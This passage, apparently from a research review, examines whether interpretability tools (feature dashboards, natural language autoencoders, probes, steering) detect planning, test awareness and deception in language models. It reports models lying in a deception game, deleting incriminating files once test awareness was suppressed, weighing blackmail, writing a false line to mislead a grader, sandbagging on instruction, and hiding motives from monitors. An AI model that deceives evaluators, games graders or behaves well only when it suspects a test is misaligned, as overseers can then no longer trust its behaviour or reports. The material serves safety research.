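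Free text takes far more computation to produce than SAE features and their labels. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. SAE features take almost no computation once the dictionary exists, and each label is written once and reused. Averaging activations before passing them to the NLA would reduce the computation, but brief signals can get lost, as with turn-averaged SAEs. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, secret words became harder to recover as the averaging window grew, while signs that a model had made something up became easier to find until the window extended past the invented passage.

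A dashboard is also easier to check than an NLA explanation. Its label may be wrong, but the texts behind it are on the same page, and a fixed calculation determines when the feature is active. An NLA explanation comes with no evidence, and a reader cannot see which part of the activation led to which sentence. The reader can compare the explanation with the source text, sample it again, look at neighbouring tokens or test it with another method, but these checks take time, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses.

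The most direct comparison so far, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found no winner. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one after the researchers renamed its parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, using the transcript alone or with help from an oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features.

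None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model studied. Their outputs were sometimes useful, but just as often irrelevant or misleading. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, in which case better descriptions of activations wouldn't help.

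## Would a dashboard show that a model is planning ahead?

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break after the first line, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a suitable word only at the end.

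Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features at the line break. With the second line already written as far as "starving", suppressing the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%. When Haiku wrote the whole line again with these features suppressed, the earlier words changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". This fits a second graph, for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Haiku seems to have chosen "like a" partly because it leads to "rabbit".

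The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green", trying each token of the prompt in turn. This had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a line that had ended in "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may have lacked features for the other words, or Haiku may not always plan.

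### One feature for reading and planning

As far as Lindsey and colleagues could tell, Haiku represents planned words with the same features that respond to those words in ordinary text, rather than special ones. For example, the "green" feature they found in another poem fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

A dashboard for the "rabbit" feature would therefore probably show passages about rabbits, list "rabbit" among its promoted tokens and carry the label "rabbit", all of which would be correct. In the couplet, the feature is part of a plan because it is active before the word "rabbit" appears and influences the words leading up to it, but the dashboard shows neither of these facts.

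The reference corpus might contain a few examples of the feature firing before its word. Suppose the feature fires 100,000 times, including 50 times at a line break before a rhyme. The 20 strongest firings are unlikely to include any of those 50, and a random sample of 20 would include one only about 1% of the time. A reader who found one would see a highlighted line break in a poem and could easily dismiss it as noise.

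On this account, planning is a way the model uses a feature, so searching the labels for "planning" would miss it even if the dictionary and the labels were perfect. The search might find a feature for project schedules and holiday itineraries, but that feature would fire on text about plans whether or not the model was itself planning ahead.

Listing the active features at each token of the couplet would come closer to showing planning, because "rabbit" would appear at the line break. But a line about a carrot might activate the "rabbit" feature even if the model had no plan to mention one. Distinguishing planning from mere association requires an intervention, as it did for the "Texas" feature in the question about Dallas.

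A natural language autoencoder can also describe what the model seems likely to write next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried one on the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation described the verse as probably heading for a joke or rhyme about a rabbit. To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

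With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive the reconstruction intact. The explanation identified the planned word but could not show how the model gets from that word to the rest of the line.

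### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out a definition based on the Haiku experiment. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

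In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. It would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. The "rabbit" features in Haiku meet the conditions for both, since they affect the final word and the comparison before it.

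The definition requires causal evidence because predicting a model's later output from its activations does not show that the model plans. If a model only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the model needs no plan to count.

### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of whether a model plans ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before the noun, so it needs some information about which noun is coming. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 such descriptions, 105 of which called for "an", and tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

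All five models usually got "a" right, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a". A second task, in which animals leave a group and the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 2", gave similar results. Some of the smaller models got the number right but the verb wrong, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb.

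The researchers used two panels of the ordinary dashboard to find features that might be involved in planning. They selected features that were active just before the article and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in five of their ten top-activating texts. Dashboards are therefore useful for finding such features if the investigator already knows which word to look for and where.

Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither switching the features off nor boosting them had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

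An "accountant" feature might promote the token "an" directly. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. The effects were much weaker, so the noun features must work partly through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. However, the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog", where they consider this explanation much less plausible.

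The results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the interventions mostly failed because the researchers found few planning features to change. The few they did find responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender.

### Couplets in open models

The Qwen models showed much less planning when they wrote couplets. In the larger ones, Hanna and Ameisen found features that detect when the end of a line is near. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound forward. The model can therefore write most of the second line before it uses the rhyme.

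The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the line also changed, but the new wording didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old wording. When they removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either wording. They found some features that prepare a short phrase, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

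In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from experiments on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

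Maar and colleagues also took the second lines the models had written without steering, removed the last word, and asked each model to complete the line without seeing the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines did lead towards it. They conclude that planning occurs in models from 1 billion parameters upward. Their test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it only requires a line to make its rhyme more likely than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's requires the steered line to make the new rhyme more likely than the original line did.

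Steering the last word of the first line also doesn't show whether the model has planned a rhyme. It may act much like replacing that word in the prompt, so the model could still pick up the new rhyme later by attending back to that word. Changing the rhyme by steering at the line break is stronger evidence of a plan because the line break has no sound of its own.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes to predict the final word of the couplet. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the next token, which suggests that rhyme information collects there. They then replaced the activation at each position with one from a prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the model's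 second line switched to the other rhyme. These are the results with the activation replaced at every layer:

| Model | Replaced at line break | Replaced at last word of first line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 75% |

Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The other models also had this information there but relied on the last word before it. In Gemma 3 27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from that word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui replaced the output of five attention heads there and reproduced about 90% of the largest effect they got from replacing the whole activation at a single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 67% and 2% is far too large to be explained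 by the small sample.

A probe or an accurate feature label could therefore suggest a plan at the line break even when the model doesn't use one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B.

One attempt to reproduce the Haiku result in small models shows how easily an intervention can be misread. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting a feature for "around" at one token of a Gemma prompt raised the probability of that word from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, and injecting it elsewhere had no effect. But the effective token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the rhyme, where a model could choose the word without planning. Jacopin corrected the claim in a July revision.

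In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected features at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. In one set from Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme.

The follow-up also tested for planning without relying on the dictionary, which might have missed the planning features. Jacopin replaced Gemma's entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. The two activations did differ, so the line break held some information about the word, but the model did not detectably use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how widely the Haiku result applies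 and does not dispute the original finding.

### From one word to many steps

In all these experiments, the plan concerns a single word or sound. In the couplets, the planned word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in the article task it comes immediately after the article. A plan to find a password, copy some files and delete the log would involve several actions in a particular order. It might have to last for thousands of tokens and change when something went wrong. If a model built such a plan from ordinary features, the pages for "password", "copy" and "delete" could all be accurate and still not show the plan.

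None of these studies recovered a plan with several ordered steps from a language model's activations. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) calls the evidence for systematic planning limited and notes that earlier work mostly found short-term patterns. The closest examples come from networks trained on games. Ma and Rui cite evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, and Jacopin cites a study that located path representations in a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Plans are easier to identify in games because researchers know the possible moves and can compare a suspected plan with what the network does next.

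Behavioural tests can show that a model carries out several steps internally. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trains models on problems that require a fixed number of planning steps, with no examples of the steps and no easier problems to learn from first. A model that beats chance must have worked through the steps internally. But a correct answer doesn't show what the steps are, where they are in the activations, or how to read them.

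Longer plans are also hard to study with attribution graphs, because researchers usually start from a word the model produced and trace its causes backward. A hidden goal might influence many decisions without producing any single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, but they have not tried this for planning. The Qwen models they studied were too weak at complex planning tasks for a good test.

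They also suspect that the training method affects how much a model plans. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model predicted the wrong one, so a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees "an" before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, which may train it to plan more.

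## Would a dashboard show that a model suspects it is being tested?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether people are testing it or using it for real work. The most studied part is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Researchers can set a result aside if the model writes that the scenario looks like a test, but not if it recognises the test without mentioning it.

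A model can even mention being tested less often than its predecessor while recognising tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When the institute asked about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

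In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic declines to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It did so because the model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic presumed that the model also suspected this when it didn't write it.

### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit in which feature dashboards were useful. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer, compared an early version of the model with the final one, and ranked features by how much their average activation had grown. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the features with the largest increases included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The researchers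 inferred these meanings from the texts that activated each feature most and the tokens it promoted. For example, the feature for fake content fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

The same rankings contained features for fragments of words and for colons in data files. The researchers had replaced the automatic labels of the four relevant features with ones written by hand, none of which mentions being tested. The page for "fake or suspicious content" would look the same whether the model used the feature for a forged invoice or for its own situation. Searching the labels for "evaluation" would have missed this feature. The comparison between versions drew attention to it, and the dashboard then helped to interpret it.

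The researchers found six more features less systematically, such as by checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested. The labels of these six include "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The researchers also derived four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one, they subtracted the activation for a statement that a scenario is real from the activation for a statement that it is fictional.

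They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in 100 scenarios. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made these statements less common. Suppressing some also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most directions led to misconduct in only 1–5% or none. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced the statements less and produced no misconduct, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering.

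In one scenario, the model had a chance to delete files that incriminated it while maintenance was going unlogged. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with being tested. This suggests that unstated awareness of the test contributed to the refusal. However, the model also stopped discussing whether to delete the files, so suppressing the direction may simply have damaged its reasoning.

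The effect varied with the scenario. Misconduct rose from zero to one to a few cases in 50 in a research sabotage test, but stayed at zero in a financial crimes test. In longer audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test reminds it of its ethical principles.

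Suppressing a feature can change behaviour even if the feature normally has little influence. The researchers checked for this in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the combined activation of the four original features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

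Evidence from other models is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing awareness makes covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it makes such behaviour less common. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing stated awareness had little effect on the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour.

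### What else a steering direction might contain

If a direction combines awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well, suppressing it will change both, even if one doesn't affect the other. Anthropic thought this unlikely for its own directions, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found more reason for concern when it tested four of the contrasts from Claude system cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. A newly designed direction could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength, so less awareness did not have to mean more harm in that model.

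Unrelated features can also have surprisingly large effects. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, told Llama 3.3 70B to answer questions about hazardous knowledge badly, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with SAE features and measured how much of the loss each one reversed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

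The best of the features they had chosen as relevant recovered 25%, for an accuracy of about 26%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, for an accuracy of about 25%. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Steering may have worked here partly by disrupting the instruction to do badly, which would explain why the emoticon feature did so well. Anthropic's results with ten random features make this explanation less likely for Sonnet 4.5.

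### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes each activation in English. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out its commands to software tools. A grading model then checked the autoencoder's 50 explanations for any reference to a test. An explanation that named the coding benchmark SWE-bench counted, but one that only described careful analysis of code didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their judgements agreed with the grader's 97% of the time.

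One flagged explanation was enough to flag a transcript, so even rare errors could add up. If the grader wrongly flags a share $p$ of explanations, and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{share of transcripts flagged by mistake} = 1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

which is about 5% for $p = 0.1\%$ and 78% for $p = 3\%$. On real use the measured rates were low. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

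The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's announcement of the method gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26% for SWE-bench Verified. The comparison used only 50 Claude Code transcripts, so the true rate for Claude Code could be as high as about 14%. Rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence by themselves, while the 26% rate is much harder to attribute to noise.

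In the best-known example, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Across the whole blackmail evaluation, though, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read what the model had written. The model's remarks about testing took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. If 20 tokens in 4,000 show awareness, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 22% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because the NLA's explanations didn't mention a test even for tokens next to such remarks.

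Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations that should make it more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the flag rate followed. The first was the comparison of evaluations with real use. In the second, they steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. The flag rate moved as expected on all six evaluations they tried, even on exams where the model never mentioned a test. In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

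The manipulations support using the method to compare evaluations, but they don't fully separate suspicion from simpler explanations. An NLA might describe the steering direction because the researchers had added it, regardless of how the model interpreted it. Rewriting an exam question removes both the exam format and the grounds for suspicion. The researchers also caution that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, since the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary.

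### Reasoning about the grader

A model may also form an idea of how its work will be scored. Hobbhahn describes models that reason about what the grader wants and search for files with names such as "grader.py". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote no such reasoning during a training task. The task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone can see from the script that the line is false, but the NLA explanations add a motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to verify.

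A simpler experiment with Opus 4.6 made such a claim testable. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its background instructions that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA explanations did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this might be an alignment test.

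The code might have influenced the model only by making it think of even numbers. To test this, the researchers edited the explanations as they had for the rabbit couplet, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference at one token, the bracket that closes the line of code. The model gave odd numbers more often than after random steering of the same kind. The edit did not add odd numbers to the text, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and other small details, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

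### Recognising test-like text

A model can represent a passage as an exam question without representing anything about its own situation, just as it would when reading a book of past exam papers. A probe trained on benchmark questions and real users' messages may therefore learn to recognise layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite users' questions in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. The table shows how often two kinds of probe classified each type of prompt as an evaluation:

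| Prompt | Usual training | Training balanced by format |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User's question in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User's question | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conversational test item | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe's output matched the format almost perfectly. Rewriting users' questions in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, barely changed its output. The balanced probe did much better, but it had seen examples of all four types in training and might have learned to recognise their sources. Devbunova concludes only that the usual method can't isolate evaluation awareness, and leaves open whether models have it.

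Another way to avoid the problem is to build the probe from prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In every model, the probe at the best layer separated an honesty benchmark from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a random benchmark prompt scores as more test-like than a random user message, so guessing gives 0.5.

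Yet the probe's score barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did as well or better. At least 93.9% of each model's responses didn't mention a test, so there was little to predict. Steering with the probe's direction did make four of the models mention tests more often, though the effect was irregular in one of them. The Olmo 3 models partly separated the two kinds of prompt even before any training as assistants. Recognizing kinds of text would explain this at least as well as the models having a belief about their own situation.

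Models trained to behave differently during tests provide firmer evidence, because their behaviour shows whether they have treated something as a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often during evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used type hints more often in evaluations, one model by 7 percentage points and the other by 65. Probes trained without coding tasks detected the evaluations with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

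*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates directions for recognising the situation from directions for choosing an action in a model of this type. Steering with a recognition direction increased the test behaviour but did not proportionally increase statements about testing. A model can therefore act on its recognition of a test without saying so, at least after training of this kind.

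### A model trained to mark its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answers whenever it believes it is being tested. They did this with about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way. Further training taught the model not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning. It almost stopped mentioning tests, except on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where it still remarked on test-like questions in up to 20% of cases. When told in the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol in under 1% of answers on every dataset. When told that it was one, the model used the symbol more often on a set of harmful requests, with the rate rising from 5.0% to 94.3%.

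The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations on four datasets, using tools built for the original model. These are the best results for each type of tool:

| Tool | Versions tried | Median AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10 | 0.66 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.72 | 0.52–0.82 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.63 | 0.52–0.72 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best-performing versions. A copy of the model with no oracle training reached 0.58 when the researchers chose its best version the same way. On one dataset, all three tools performed close to chance.

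The symbol may be an imperfect label for suspicion. When the prompt didn't mention testing, the model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test-like question, and slightly less often where the original model had remarked on the intent behind a request. When the model worked as an agent with software tools, it rarely used the symbol, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The study did not try SAE features or NLAs, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

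## Would a dashboard show that a model is deceiving someone?

Public dictionaries contain many features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", so researchers can check whether these features fire when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues did this in *The Secret Agenda* (2025) with a game in which lying is the easiest way to win.

The test is adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads a scripted record of five rounds and part of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president, and two other players demand to know whether it is a Fascist or a Liberal. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The model then writes its speech.

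All 38 models lied at least once. This was an easy threshold to meet, since the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30 and the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. All six models tested on a version that replaced the political parties with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

### Deception features during the lies

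DeLeeuw and colleagues could examine features in only a few of these models. For Gemma 2, they searched the Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching features fired when the model lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" usually did not fire. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

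They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with a tool from Goodfire that sets a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They tried more than 100 features related to deception, concealment, identity and similar themes. With the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either extreme, the model still lied about its side, claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked for at least some topics.

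There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text barely coherent. Maximising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising a feature for people falling for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ignored the labels. They gave a compressed Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared the average feature activations for answers in which the model made the trade and answers in which it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and a dictionary for a smaller Llama model showed a similar separation.

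DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled features carry information that a search by label misses. But the groups may have separated by whether the model made an illegal trade, which is different from lying about it. In the smaller model, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns", as one would expect if some answers contain an order to buy shares and others don't. A visible gap between clusters also doesn't show how well the features would classify new answers.

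The study was a pilot with no computing budget, and its evidence about deception features is limited. Those features may not have activated because their labels were wrong, or because the dictionary of about 16,000 features had none for this kind of lie. Some of the lies about insider trading came from an earlier experiment with GPT-4, so Gemma was only processing them as input. The secrecy feature might have activated because the game is about secret roles, in which case it would activate on an honest speech too.

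The steering results are also hard to interpret. Suppressing a feature for deception doesn't change the prompt, which still gives the model its role and a reason to deny it. The incoherent outputs suggest that the steering was strong enough to affect the model. But the researchers acknowledge that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them would also make the model incoherent.

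### Texts about lying and lies

A likely reason the deception features don't activate is that text about deception differs from text that deceives. A labelling model can usually recognise a lie in a passage only if the text reveals it, with words such as "lied" or "betrayed", so the features it labels as deception will tend to be ones that activate on discussions of deception. When the leader of the slugs writes "I am a Snail", the sentence contains no such words, and an honest snail could write the same thing.

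The model also has to compute different things in the two cases. Representing deception as a topic helps it continue an article about a fraud trial. To write the slug leader's speech, it has to work out what a loyal snail would say. It may represent that the speech is false without activating the features it uses for articles about fraud. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the lying features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

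DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They could do so by collecting identically worded statements that are true in one game and false in another, and looking for features that distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The feature for people falling for tricks suggests that the two kinds of representation are not completely separate, since its label describes a topic but activating it produced lies.

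### Is deception one thing inside a model?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use research on animals to distinguish strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, from other misleading behavior. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, so neither is deceiving strategically. A poker player who bluffs is, because the player bluffs to affect what an opponent believes and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled.

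It is often unclear whether a language model is deceiving someone or following a learned habit. In one experiment, a model summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may be hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without representing the monitor at all. The summaries could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the circumstances, for example by telling the model that nobody is monitoring it.

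Deception is defined by beliefs and aims, so it may not correspond to any single part of a model's computation. Refusal is an encouraging case because some models have one direction that reliably triggers it. But some interpretability researchers argue that deception may consist of several parts, such as representations of what is true and of what the listener believes, and a goal that a false belief would serve. Each part could have an accurate dashboard even if no feature represented the combination. Deception might be even more diffuse, like a chess program's preference for a move, which comes from searching many positions and isn't stored in any one step of the search.

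Others reply that a useful detector doesn't need a complete theory of deception. If researchers can find a model's assessment of whether a statement is true, they can compare it with what the model says. There is some evidence that models handle this assessment separately from the decision to lie. But a method that works for simple facts, such as the location of Paris, may fail for a judgement such as "this safeguard is adequate". The method would also miss a model that says whatever the listener wants to hear without representing whether it is true.

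The argument shows only that a single deception feature might not exist. Researchers can use a probe to test this without first explaining how deception works, but they need correctly labeled examples to train it.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Much of the later work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal." The probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence is not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction affects the model.

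The probe then scores a new response by averaging over its $T$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b\big)$$

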